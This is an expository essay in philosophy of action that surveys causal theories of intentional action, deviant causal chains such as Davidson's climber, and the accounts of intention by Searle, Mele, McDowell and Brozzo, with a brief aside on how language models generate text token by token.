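# Intentions in Action and Proximal Intentions in Humans and Language Models

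## Why an intention can cause the right movement in the wrong way

Philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. A person's arm may go up because he raises it or because somebody tickles him in his sleep, and an onlooker might see no difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over when we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it. Many philosophers answer that a cause is left over. On the causal theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes as possibly the most widely accepted view, a movement is an intentional action because certain mental states caused it, usually desires, beliefs and intentions. An intention is the state of having settled on doing something.

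The theory has a well-known problem. An intention can cause exactly the movement a person intended, even though the person didn't make that movement intentionally. In trying to solve this problem, philosophers have come to ask what an intention does during a movement as well as before it.

### Davidson's theory and the climber

Donald Davidson gave the causal theory its modern form in a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He began with the ordinary explanations people give for their actions, such as a man saying that he flipped a switch because he wanted to turn on the light. This explanation points to what Davidson called a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (he wants to turn on the light) and a belief that this action is of that kind (flipping this switch will do it). The same movement of his hand also warns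 a prowler that somebody is home, but the man does not warn him intentionally, because he doesn't know the prowler is there.

So far this gives only a match between reason and action, and Davidson argued that a match is not enough. Someone can have a reason to do a thing, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber wanting a haircut. He might also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. For Davidson, this is true because his desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for a soda did not. Davidson's opponents, many of them followers of the later Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible, not by causing it. Davidson replied that they then had to explain what "because"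 means in "he went because he wanted a haircut", and philosophers who reject the causal theory are still trying to do so.

The argument so far, if it works, shows that a reason must cause the action it explains, but not that a movement is an action whenever a matching reason causes it. In a 1963 footnote, Davidson hoped that somebody would eventually supply the full set of conditions. By 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up that hope because of a single example.

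A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally.

The climber's case meets all the theory's conditions. He has the attitude and the belief, and together they cause the very movement they give him reason to make. Davidson saw that adding a link to the theory only moves the problem. Suppose the attitude and the belief must first cause the climber to want to relax his grip, and this want must then cause the relaxing. The want may still cause his hand to open by making him nervous.

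Replacing wants with intentions, as most later versions of the theory do, does not help either. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that desires do not settle what a person will do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who wants clean teeth will not go to the dentist until he intends to. That seems right, and it makes for a better theory, but the climber can have an intention too. Suppose he decides to let go, and his horror at the decision makes him lose his grip. His intention to open his hand has caused his hand to open, but he still has not let go of the rope in the sense that would make him a murderer.

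A causal theory requires that a particular mental state cause a particular movement. Causes can usually produce the same effect in several ways, so it is easy to construct more counterexamples like the climber by keeping the mental state and the movement and changing what happens between them. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the action in the right way, though he despaired of saying what that way was. The climber example counts against the idea that the right cause and the right effect are enough, but it doesn't support the conclusion that reasons are not causes, and Davidson did not draw that conclusion.

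### Faults before the movement and faults after it

Philosophers call a route like the climber's a deviant causal chain. It matters where along the chain the fault lies, and Barry (2009) illustrates this with two cases in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and forms the intention to wave her hand in its face, which usually makes it run. In the first case, she remembers how viciously the cat lashes out when someone makes it move, and she loses her nerve. Her hand shakes, and the cat sees it and jumps down. In the second, she waves as she intended, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the crash scares the cat off the sill.

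Robyn does not intentionally move the cat in either story. With the ceiling fan, however, she does do something intentionally, namely wave her hand, and luck enters only between the wave and the cat. With the shaking hand she has not even waved. The fault there lies between her intention and her own body. (One could object that a shake is not quite the wave she intended. The climber's case is cleaner in this respect, since a loosened grip is precisely what he had in mind.)

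The shaking hand and the slipping grip are cases of *basic deviance*, in which an intention causes the matching bodily movement, but by a route, such as a fit of nerves, that keeps the movement from being an intentional action. The term comes from "basic action", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency explains as something a person can do without doing anything else in order to do it. Raising a hand is a basic action, unlike signalling by raising a hand. In basic deviance the person performs no action at all, whereas when the deviance occurs later in the causal chain, he performs a basic action and its result then comes about by luck.

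There is a fairly standard remedy for luck that comes later in the chain of events. People who intend a result normally have some plan for reaching it, so a theory can require that events roughly follow the plan, and Robyn's plan didn't include a falling fan. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, doubts that this is enough. He discusses another of Davidson's examples, in which a would-be killer's shot misses widely but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim. We can exclude this case by saying that the killer planned for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest. But suppose the bullet hits a protective vest and the impact knocks the victim onto a knife. The plan must now exclude knives too, and it soon contains more detail than any real killer has in mind. This is a fair objection if plans have to list every step. It seems less serious if the plan only has to be right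 in outline, since being trampled by pigs departs from almost any outline of a shooting. Davidson himself was unsure whether this kind of case could be solved.

He thought the difficulty with the climber was insurmountable. Plans are of little use here because a plan sets out the means to a result, and a basic action has hardly any. If the climber has a plan, it is to open his hands, and his hands did open, so what happened matches the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several proposals for solving basic deviance but no standard solution. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, for instance, each proposed that the movement must be sensitive to what the person intends and to what the situation requires. The climber's hands fail that test because they would not have opened differently if the rope had been stickier, as they would have if he had been letting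 go on purpose.

### Guidance during the movement

Differences of that kind show up while the hands are opening. Harry Frankfurt had made the general point in "The Problem of Action" (1978). As he understood causal theories, they distinguish actions from mere movements only by what came before them, so two movements could be identical as they happen and differ only in their past. He thought this misses the most obvious fact about acting, which is that a person who is doing something is in touch with his body's movements throughout, in a way that he is not when his body moves without his moving it. A theory that considers only earlier causes allows that, as soon as the action starts, he "loses all connection with the movements of his body" (quoted in the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*), which is very nearly what happens to the climber.

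Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action when the person is guiding it as it occurs. He based this idea of guidance on purposive behaviour. In the definition Di Nucci quotes, behaviour is purposive when it would be adjusted to compensate for disturbances, and when the source of a disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. Suppose someone jogs a woman's elbow while she is reaching for a cup, and her hand swerves and then comes back. The jog explains the swerve but not the return, which depends on a separate mechanism that was ready to correct the reach. Such a mechanism can also work without the person's guidance, as when a sleeper's breathing adjusts itself. So Frankfurt needed to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by something that merely goes on inside him, and the lecture notes fairly list this as a problem his account has to solve.

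Guidance does not require constant intervention. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill, content with his speed and direction, and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in.

These objections refute a version of the causal theory that allows only prior causes, but it is not clear that anyone has to hold that version. The lecture notes give the example of someone swimming the English Channel, whose intention sustains the swimming. If she drops the intention, she climbs aboard the boat, so the intention is a cause that works during the swim as well as before it. Davidson had already remarked in 1963 that standing purposes give direction to the whole enterprise of driving a car or swimming the Hellespont, and that people adjust what they do as information comes in. Frankfurt's description is therefore somewhat unfair to him. It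 still has force as a criticism, because Davidson never turned the remark into a condition on intentional action and did not use it when he discussed the climber.

Philosophers have developed Frankfurt's point in two ways. Di Nucci wants to drop the causal theory and define action by control, which the climber and the man who startles the pigs both lack. Others keep the causal theory but require the intention itself to guide the movement. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* traces this approach to Irving Thalberg, who was inspired by Frankfurt, and finds related ideas in John Searle and Alfred Mele. Di Nucci argues that appealing to intentions that "guide and sustain" does not help with deviance. But he is arguing against attempts to add more detail to the intention's content, and he grants in a footnote that other strategies may escape his argument. It leaves largely untouched the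 claim that an intention has to be causally active while the movement unfolds.

The climber's case makes it appealing to say that an intention must keep causing a movement while the movement happens. Suppose the climber decides to let go, the decision unnerves him, and he changes his mind while his fingers are slipping. His hand opens anyway, because by now his nerves are enough to open it whatever he intends. If he had been letting go on purpose, he could have changed his mind at the same moment and tightened his grip. A theory that requires only a prior cause can't rule out the fit of nerves, since the intention has already met that requirement when the hand begins to open. A theory that requires the cause to keep working during the movement may rule it out, though a fit of nerves can last, and we can imagine an intention that feeds it from beginning to end.

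### The executive role

In such a theory, the *executive role* of an intention is to start, sustain, guide and end an action. When a woman carries a full cup of tea across a room, her intention starts the action by getting her moving. It sustains the action through its continued causal influence, so she would stop or do something else if she lost the intention. It guides the action when she slows down because the tea is near the rim, and it ends the action once she has put the cup on the table, so she doesn't keep walking.

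An intention can play one of these parts without playing the others. The climber's intention starts a movement by making him nervous, and then does nothing more. A man reciting a prayer he learned as a child may need an intention to begin and perhaps another to stop, with habit supplying most of the words between. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* also questions, against Bishop, whether one intention fills the whole role. If the same intention starts and steers a movement, it has to last as long as the movement does. If they are different intentions, we need an explanation of how they work together.

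The same question arises for a language model because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An internal state that helped start a sentence might keep shaping every later token, or it might stop having an effect early on, leaving the words already written to determine the rest. A reader could not tell from the finished sentence which had happened.

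## Searle's intention in action

John Searle argued that people have two kinds of intention, and that the climber lacks the kind that makes a movement an action. He developed the idea in "The Intentionality of Intention and Action", a paper published in 1979 and again in 1980, and then at length in his book *Intentionality* (1983). A person forms a *prior intention* before he begins to act. He has an *intention in action* while he is acting, and it causes his body to move. On Searle's view, every action contains an intention in action, but many actions have no prior intention.

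### What it takes to carry out an intention

Searle began with mental states in general, such as beliefs, desires, fears and intentions. These are all about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality. The term is misleading, since intending to do something is only one case of it. In *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle (1986) divides each such state into a content and a type. A woman can believe that she will leave the room, want to leave it, or intend to leave it, and these three states have the same content but differ in type.

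A mental state's content determines its *conditions of satisfaction*, which are what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled, or an intention to be carried out. States also differ in their *direction of fit*. If a man believes that the door is shut and it is open, his belief is at fault and he ought to give it up. If he intends to shut the door and it stays open, his intention is not at fault, and he needs to push the door. Joëlle Proust (2003), in her chapter *Action*, describes beliefs and perceptions as having a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desires and intentions a world-to-mind one.

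This doesn't yet separate an intention from a desire. Leo Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, points out that a state of affairs satisfies a desire, while an action satisfies an intention. If the wind blows a door shut, a man who merely wanted it shut has what he wanted, but a man who intended to shut it has not carried out his intention and no longer can.

Searle accounted for the difference by arguing that intentions have *causal self-reference*, meaning that an intention's content requires that very intention to cause what it represents. He thought perception has the same feature, but with the causation in the opposite direction. A person sees a flower, rather than hallucinating one, only if the flower causes her experience of it.

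Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, uses the example of raising an arm to set out the contents of an intention in action and a prior intention. The content of the intention in action is that this very intention causes my arm to go up. The content of the prior intention includes the first, namely that this prior intention causes an intention in action of raising my arm, and that intention in action causes my arm to go up.

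The prior intention, if there is one, causes the whole action, which consists of the intention in action and the movement that intention causes. The intention in action is therefore part of the action, not its cause.

Searle also thought that the intention in action is much more specific than the prior intention. A man who plans to vote by raising his arm has probably not decided how fast to raise it or how far to bend his elbow, but his intention in action covers the speed and manner in which he raises it. Searle said that a prior intention represents an action while an intention in action presents a movement, much as remembering a flower differs from seeing it.

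### Why one kind of intention was not enough

Searle's first reason for the distinction was that people do many things intentionally without any forethought. A man sits in a chair thinking about a philosophical problem, then gets up and paces about the room. He didn't decide to pace, but the pacing is no twitch either. In ordinary conversation people rarely work out what they are going to say next; they just say it. A theory that looks for an intention before every action has to invent one for each of these cases. Searle could say that the speaker means to say what she says while she is saying it, and leave it there. (He did not have to claim that nothing happens in her beforehand. As Proust reads him, the intention in action comes slightly before the movement, because it has to cause it.)

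Explaining planned actions also requires the distinction. Someone who drives to the office has a prior intention to drive there, and on the way he shifts gear dozens of times. His plan did not include the individual shifts, but each one is intentional because he has an intention in action when he makes it.

He also relied on two laboratory cases that separate the mental part of an action from the bodily movement. In one, which goes back to William James, a patient with an anaesthetised arm is told in a dark room to raise it while somebody holds it at his side. He tries, believes he has succeeded, and is surprised to learn the arm never moved. In the other, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' motor cortex with an electrode and their limbs moved. According to Searle, the patients typically said something like "I didn't do that – you did it." The limb might have moved exactly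 as in an ordinary action, but the patients had no experience of trying to move it.

These cases are good evidence that people can try to move without moving and can move without trying, and that they can tell whether they are trying without watching their limbs. The cases are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. James's patient certainly tried to raise his arm, but his trying may not have had a content that referred to itself. Neither case can show that an intention keeps working during a movement, because James's patient did not move and Penfield's patients did not intend to.

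### The climber, step by step

Suppose the climber has decided to let go of the rope but has not begun to. He has a prior intention. For him to carry it out, it must cause an intention in action of opening his hand, and this intention in action must cause the hand to open. Instead, the decision horrifies him, and his horror makes his grip fail and his hand open. His prior intention has caused the movement, but he never started trying to open his hand, so there was no intention in action and therefore no action. Because his prior intention was to perform an action, he has not carried it out, even though his hand moved as he had planned.

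Searle's account improves on checking events against the climber's plan, because Searle can say that the plan was for the climber to open his hands, not just for them to come open. The account also covers Davidson's original story, in which the climber has only a wish and a belief. Pacherie notes that this climber may have no prior intention, and he has no intention in action either.

Pacherie calls this a partial answer because it leaves open how a prior intention has to be connected to the intention in action that carries it out. A further problem is that, as Keil observes in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, we can easily change the story so that the climber loses control of his hands after forming the intention to let go at once. Some versions of this are harmless to Searle, because a man who has resolved to let go this instant may still not have started trying. But suppose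 the climber is beginning to open his hand, and his horror at what he is doing makes the hand go slack before his muscles have responded in the ordinary way. He then has an intention in action, and it has caused his hand to open. This satisfies the intention's content, that the hand open as a result of this intention in action, but he still did not let go intentionally.

Searle knew that the causal chain from an intention in action to a bodily movement could be deviant. In his example, someone has secretly rigged a man's arm so that whenever he tries to raise it, another person makes it go up. The man has the right intention in action, and in some sense it causes his arm to rise, but raising the arm is not his action. Searle dealt with the case by stipulating that an intention in action is not satisfied if other agents or other intentional states intervene.

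Proust thinks it is illegitimate to rule out such cases by stipulation if intentions in action are regularly open to outside influence. She offers echopraxia as evidence that they are. People with this condition, which doctors find mainly in schizophrenic patients, copy movements they see others make. They know they are moving and experience trying to move, but report that something made them do it. This shows that people can acquire an intention in action without any reason of their own. It is less clear that echopraxia undermines Searle's stipulation, which concerns what happens between the intention in action and the movement, not how the intention arose.

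A better objection is that the stipulation covers too little. It does cover the horrified climber, because his horror at killing a man is a mental state about something and comes between his intention and the movement of his hand. But suppose the brain event that realises his intention also irritates a damaged nerve, causing a spasm that opens his hand. No other person or mental state has interfered, yet the opening of his hand is no more an action than it was in the first case.

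### Continuous efficacy and planable regularity

In *Intentionality* Searle therefore added two general conditions on how an intention causes its result. First, the content of the intention must be effective throughout the process, so that the intention brings about the result *because* of what it is an intention to do. Second, the process must have what he called planable regularity, meaning it must work reliably enough for someone to count on it when making plans.

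The continuous efficacy condition rules out the case of the climber's hands. His horror depends on the content of his intention, since an intention to scratch his ear would not have horrified him. But once he is horrified, that content no longer affects how his hand moves. Had he meant to ease his grip slowly, or to loosen only two fingers, the whole hand would have gone slack anyway. The spasm fails the condition for the same reason. In the rigged arm case, the man's intention causes another person to take over, and that person's intention then determines how the arm moves.

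Planable regularity is more useful for luck that comes after the movement. When the would-be killer's bullet misses and startles the pigs, his finger has moved as he meant it to, but the killing is not intentional because nobody could have relied on the pigs. The condition also sensibly allows strange causal routes. If a prosthetic hand opens whenever its wearer tries to open it, she can plan on this, and it would be odd to deny, just because the signal runs through a battery, that she opens it intentionally.

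Regularity alone, however, would not make a movement something a person does. If the climber's hand went into spasm every time he tried to open it, and he had learned to expect this, he could use the spasm to get rid of the rope, much as he might use a lever. But the spasm would still not be something he does in the way that opening his hand is.

Keil is sceptical of every attempt to say which causal routes are the right ones, and defends Davidson's view that it can't be done. He argues that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains, and that whatever happens to the climber breaks no natural law. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify deviance through physiology. It seems less of a problem for planable regularity, which depends on what people can count on rather than on a distinction in nature. But Keil also points out that everything people do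 turns out slightly differently from what they expected, usually without harm, so Searle would have to say how regular a route must be. Searle could reasonably answer that the word "intentionally" is vague in the same places.

Continuous efficacy is similar to, but not quite the same as, Frankfurt's demand that a person be in touch with his movement throughout. Suppose a man's intention to raise his arm fixes all the commands to his muscles at the start and then vanishes. The arm goes up exactly as he intended and because he intended it, and no horror or spasm interrupts the causal chain. The intention's content shaped every stage of the movement, although the intention itself was gone before the arm was halfway up. If Searle's condition requires only an unbroken chain of this kind, it excludes the climber without requiring that an intention last as long as the action.

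Philosophers disagree about whether Searle meant to require more. On Pacherie's reading, an intention in action guides and monitors the action until it is complete, which is why the name suits it. Proust finds it unclear whether either of Searle's two kinds of intention has the function of controlling an action as it unfolds. Searle described an intention in action as the intention people have while they are acting, which supports Pacherie's reading. But the content he gave it supports Proust's doubt, because it requires that the arm go up as a result of the intention, and a trigger would be enough for that.

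### Whether self-reference does any work

If the two added conditions exclude the climber, it is fair to ask what causal self-reference was for. One complaint is that it merely states the demand for the right causal route and does not explain which route is right. Proust's notation makes the complaint easy to see. She writes the structure of a simple action as

ia (this ia causes bm) CAUSES BM

where *ia* is the intention in action and *bm* the bodily movement. The brackets hold what the intention represents, and the capitals stand for what really happens. Writing "causes" inside the brackets does nothing to make the intention cause anything. James's patient had everything inside the brackets and his arm stayed where it was. On Searle's own account, an intention moves a limb because a brain state realises it, and that brain state has the job of setting off the muscles. A fit of nerves happens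 outside the brackets, so nothing inside them can keep it out.

Searle can reasonably reply that self-reference was meant to specify what counts as success, not to serve as a mechanism. It does seem to explain why the man whose door blew shut has not carried out his intention, and to give the right verdict on the climber who was horrified before he had begun to let go. But for the climber who is horrified once he has begun, the verdict depends entirely on continuous efficacy, and it would be the same if the content of his intention were simply that the hand open.

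Alfred Mele criticized the thesis itself a few years after the book appeared. He argued that the main arguments for it do not succeed, either in Searle's version or in a similar one by Gilbert Harman, and that it is a doubtful account of what people intend. A man who intends to clean his stove today has in mind the stove and the cleaning. It may well be true that he carries out his intention only if the intention leads him to clean the stove, but this could be a fact about what carrying out an intention is, rather than something he intended. We do not usually suppose that a person must aim at everything his success requires.

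Self-reference may still be a harmless way of stating what carrying out an intention requires. But Searle held that the causal condition is part of the intention's content, not just part of the philosopher's account of it.

### Infants, animals and absent-minded drivers

In 1991, David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell all raised another objection to Searle's stronger claim. They agreed that an intention has to cause what it is an intention to do, but thought Searle had made the content of perceptions and intentions too sophisticated. A baby who grabs a rattle has presumably never thought about causes, let alone about her own intentions. This is awkward because one attraction of intentions in action was that they let us say babies and animals act, even if they never plan anything.

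According to Pacherie, Searle replies that a philosopher needs words such as "cause" and "this intention" to spell out the content of an intention, but the person who has the intention doesn't need those concepts or any thoughts about her own mind. She has an experience of acting. Raising an arm feels different from finding that it is going up, and she experiences the causal condition as the feeling of making it go up.

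Pacherie rightly accepts the distinction between a content and a philosopher's description of it, but she thinks Searle still has to explain how the causal condition could be part of the content of a baby's intention. She suggests that the content of an intention in action is non-conceptual. A person who looks at a mountain range may believe that some of the peaks are jagged, but she sees their shapes in far more detail than the word "jagged" conveys, and she can see them without having the word. Similarly, "raising my arm" describes many different movements, which vary in speed and in which part of the arm leads, and an intention in action specifies one of them without using concepts. But a prior intention requires concepts of actions and some grasp of what it is to act. So on Pacherie's version, a creature could have intentions in action all its life without ever being able to form a prior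 intention, which is roughly what we would expect of a newborn.

People often act without an experience of acting, which is a problem for an account that relies on that experience. Proust raises the case of someone who drives home absent-mindedly while listening to the radio. Searle allowed that this driver has intentions in action with no experience of acting. But if the baby's intention refers to itself by way of a feeling of making her arm move, it is hard to see how the driver's intention could do so without such a feeling. Searle compared the driver to patients with blindsight, who can use visual information about objects that they have no experience of seeing. Proust doesn't think the comparison works, because in blindsight the information still comes from an object, whereas in the driver's case the experience itself was supposed to cause the movement.

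Proust suspects that Searle put too much emphasis on the experience of acting. She imagines robots that cooperate with people and control their own movements adaptively but experience nothing. Searle would have to say that these robots move but never act. Proust thinks this claim needs an argument, since the ability to start and control a movement may be more central to action than any feeling of doing so.

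### What becomes of the prior intention

Another difficulty concerns what happens to a plan while a person is carrying it out. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, considers a woman on the kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. On Searle's theory, when she sees the green light, her prior intention begins to generate new intentions in action, which are directed at the movements of her legs rather than at crossing the street.

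Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that halfway across, she still intends a future action, which is to continue to the other side. This intention can't be one of Searle's intentions in action, because its object is that future action and not a movement of her limbs. Searle accepted the point and replied that what remains of the prior intention lasts into the crossing, shrinking as she goes and generating new intentions in action until she reaches the other side.

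The reply changes Searle's theory more than it may seem to. In the original picture, the intention in action seemed to be the only intention at work during an action. Searle now divides the executive role. As the woman walks, what remains of her prior intention sustains the action, while a series of short-lived intentions moves her legs and does most of the guiding.

McDowell finds this needlessly complicated. He also notes that it must apply to a woman who crosses on the spur of the moment. She too intends, at every step, to get to the other side, but this can't be what remains of a prior intention, because she had none. He proposes instead that nothing new needs to appear when the light changes. The prior intention *becomes* the intention in action, provided that she knows the time has come, has not forgotten or changed her mind, and nothing prevents her. It remains an intention to cross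 the street. As she walks, less of what she intends is left to do, and to have such an intention she must keep track of how far she has got. The individual steps are forms that this one intention takes. She need not intend anything in particular about her hips and knees, since most people can walk without being able to describe how their knees move.

McDowell's account seems to describe what people have in mind while they act better than Searle's does. It also resolves an oddity that Proust noticed in Searle's treatment of impulsive actions. A man who smashes a vase in a rage has no prior intention, and in Searle's theory his intention in action is only about how his arm moves, so the theory can't account for the obvious fact that he meant to break the vase. In McDowell's account, the man's intention in action can be an intention to break the vase.

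McDowell goes further and denies that the intention causes the movement. He argues that an intention in action is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological side. On his view, an intention for the future becomes the action when the time comes, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. This is harder to accept for anyone who starts from the climber, who had the intention and knew that the moment had come when his hand opened. McDowell can say that the climber's intention never turned into an action. To explain why it didn't, a causal theorist can look at what was controlling the hand, but McDowell has given up that kind of explanation. He may not mind, since he was not trying to say what actions are in more basic terms.

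However, a person can accept one of his two claims without the other. A causal theorist can agree that a single intention lasts from one kerb to the other and still hold that it is a cause of every step.

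## Mele's proximal intention

Alfred Mele agrees with Searle that an intention has to be at work while a person acts, but he thinks a more familiar kind of state plays this role. A *proximal intention* is an intention to do something now, or to go on doing it. It is the same sort of attitude as a *distal intention*, such as an intention to do something next week, but differs in when the person means to act. *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (Adams and Mele, 1989) sets out an early version of this account, drawing on Mele's talk "Proximal Intentions Versus Intentions in Action". Mele gave the full account in *Springs of Action* (1992).

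### An attitude towards a plan

Like Searle, Mele distinguishes an intention's content from the person's attitude towards it. The content is a plan. When someone intends to do something basic, such as raising an arm, her plan is just a representation of her doing it. Otherwise the plan also includes how she means to go about it. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd adopts this view and imagines a basketball player whose plan for a shot is to square up to the basket, find the rim, aim just past its front edge and follow through. The player need not put this plan into words. Mele leaves open what form a plan takes, so it might be a mental picture of the shot.

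She could have the same plan in mind while merely daydreaming about the shot. To intend it, she must have an *executive* attitude to the plan, meaning that she has settled on carrying it out and is in a state that tends to make her do so. Mele argued that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to this. A man may badly want to resign, and even expect that he will one day, without having settled on resigning. Lumer, in *The Volitive and The Executive Function Of Intentions*, argues that intentions must have a second function, drawing together what the person wants, feels and believes about the action. On his view, a state that merely drove someone's body through a plan would not be an intention.

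A woman who intends to go to the pub tomorrow has a distal intention, and when she gets up from her desk to go, she has a proximal one. *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) also gives these examples of proximal intentions: the intention to start swimming a lap at once, and the intention to keep watching a film after thinking about stopping.

People can have proximal intentions without being aware of them or having decided on them. Mele thinks that people make decisions only when they are uncertain what to do. A woman unlocking her own front door usually isn't uncertain, so she acquires the intention to unlock it without deciding anything. A proximal intention tends to start an action but doesn't guarantee one. In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes hearing his alarm, forming the intention to get up now, and lazily staying in bed.

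### One action from start to finish

Suppose a man reading in a cold room intends to close the window when he finishes the chapter. This is a distal intention, and while he reads, it does little except keep him from reconsidering whether to close it. When he reaches the end of the chapter, he intends to close the window now. This proximal intention triggers the relevant *actional mechanisms*, and he gets up. Mele borrowed that term from William Alston, and Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, explains that it stands for whatever in the brain's motor system produces bodily movements.

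His intention continues to sustain his movements as he crosses the room. If the phone rang and he abandoned the intention, he would turn round. If he stopped halfway to wonder whether the fresh air might do him good and then carried on, he would have acquired another proximal intention, to keep going.

He begins to push the window shut, and the frame sticks. Adams and Mele explain what happens next with a control model rooted in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems such as thermostats. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the temperature somebody has set, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Similarly, the man sees and feels that the window is still open when he plans to shut it, so he pushes harder. In Adams and Mele's model, information about where his hands are and how the frame is tilting comes from perception, not from his intention. The intention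 supplies the standard for correcting the movement. If he had intended to leave the window open an inch, the same sight might have made him stop pushing.

When the latch clicks, he can tell that he has done what he planned, and he goes back to his book.

A plan can be sketchy when the action starts. In one of Mele's examples, Wilma is standing at a bus stop when she sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window. She is certain he will fall, and she starts running at once, intending to save him. Her intention starts and sustains her running before it specifies where she will stand or how she will hold her arms, details she fills in as she runs. Searle, by contrast, thought the intention at work during an action was much more specific than any intention the person had beforehand.

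*Agential capacities* argues that causal theorists who appeal to an intention working through a feedback mechanism have not satisfactorily explained how individuals guide what they do. Frankfurt's account faced a similar worry, since a sleeper's breathing also corrects itself. Adams and Mele can reply that at the window the man's own intention sets the standard for correcting his movement. But this reply treats the man's guiding the movement as nothing more than his intention's guiding it, and a critic may fairly ask why the two are the same.

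### What a fit of nerves bypasses

Shepherd retells Mele's gentler version of the climber example. A philosopher wants to distract a commentator and intends to knock over a glass. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks over the glass. He intended to knock it over, and his intention caused him to do so, but he did not do it intentionally.

The account deals with the climber in two ways, depending on when he intends to let go. If he intends to let go in a minute, and his horror at the thought loosens his grip straight away, he has only a distal intention, so no proximal intention has started anything. If he intends to let go now, the account requires his proximal intention to trigger the mechanisms that would open his hand as he planned. The intention instead triggers horror, and the horror opens his hand.

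The rest of the executive role is missing too, since his intention neither sustains nor guides the slipping of his fingers.

The idea of triggering actional mechanisms doesn't give this result by itself. A tremor is also a bodily movement that the motor system helps produce. If actional mechanisms are whatever in that system produces bodily movements, then the nervous philosopher's intention did trigger some of them, by way of his nerves. Mele could require the intention to trigger them directly, without a fit of nerves in between. However, some events always occur between an intention and a muscle's movement, and we would need a way to tell which are harmless. One suggestion is that a step is harmless if the movement still depends on the intention and its plan. But this amounts to requiring that the intention sustain and guide the movement, so those parts of the executive role seem to be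 mainly what excludes the climber.

### Where Mele and Searle part

Mele and Searle agree that neither the climber nor the nervous philosopher acts intentionally, but disagree about what sort of thing the missing or ineffective intention is.

Consistent with his criticism of causal self-reference, Mele's plans do not refer to the intention itself. The plan of the man with the book is just to close the window. Adams and Mele also noticed a tension in how Searle states the content of an intention. One formulation is about the arm going up, which is a movement, and another is about the person raising the arm, which is an action. Mele's account avoids this tension because even the simplest plan represents the person as doing something.

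Searle and Mele both think that the intention causes the movement, but for Searle the intention in action is also part of the action, whereas Mele treats a proximal intention as a cause of the action. The difference matters for Asarnow's morning, when he intends to get up now but isn't getting up or, apparently, even trying to. Mele can call this a proximal intention that has failed to trigger anything. Searle's intention in action is present only when someone is acting or at least trying to, so he would have to say that Asarnow has a prior intention to do something at this very moment, which is possible but an odd use of "prior".

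Adams and Mele thought Searle's treatment of the intention in action had a worse fault: he said nothing about feedback. If an intention merely launches a movement, as a hand launches a ball, the person can't control the rest of the movement. They called this omission fatal, which seems too strong. Searle required the content of the intention to stay effective throughout, and that leaves room for feedback, even though he did not explain how it would work.

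The last difference is in what happens to the earlier intention when it is time to act. Searle accepted that some of the prior intention survives into the act, but only after O'Shaughnessy pressed him. Mele was willing to consider that a distal intention may evolve into a proximal one. The man with the book would then need no new plan when he finishes his chapter, because he already has one and now intends to carry it out at once. This is close to McDowell's view, except that for Mele the intention remains a cause of what the man does. Pacherie, however, thinks that the distal intention continues to play a role after the person forms the corresponding proximal intention, so both operate together.

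### One kind of intention or two

Brozzo argues that there is no good reason to recognise two kinds of intention. Suppose a woman intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, if she has kept track of the time, she intends to raise it now. Brozzo thinks this is the same intention expressed in different words, just as a thought about "today" becomes a thought about "yesterday" the next day. When the woman realises that the time has come, her intention gains the force to start the action, and it sustains the action for as long as she keeps it.

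Brozzo compares this with desire. A man who wants to keep a three o'clock appointment may do nothing about it until the time comes, when his desire and his belief about the time lead him to act. Nobody thinks he also needs a special "desire in action".

Searle and others could answer that the later intention is more detailed. Brozzo agrees that intentions with different contents are different intentions. If someone intends to go to a concert and then decides to go by horse-drawn carriage, she has two intentions, provided she is committed to going however she gets there. If she would go only by carriage, she has just one. But Brozzo denies that the more detailed intention has a special function. A swimmer's general intention to swim the English Channel keeps her going until she reaches the other side. Her more specific intention to use breaststroke has a planning function as well as an executive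 one, since it settles how she will swim until she notices that she is tiring and reconsiders.

It is also hard to say how detailed an intention must be to count as an intention for the present. The swimmer who intends to swim the Channel may form a more specific intention to go round an obstacle, and then an even more specific one to go round it using breaststroke. Brozzo uses the example of Wilma to show that an intention can start an action without containing much detail.

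Brozzo proposes a hierarchy of many intentions of a single kind, instead of two kinds of intention. The intention to do A lies above the intention to do B if and only if a person can do A by doing B. At a party, a guest's intention to have a drink lies above her intention to drink champagne, which lies above her intention to take a glass from a passing tray. All three intentions can both help her plan and move her to act.

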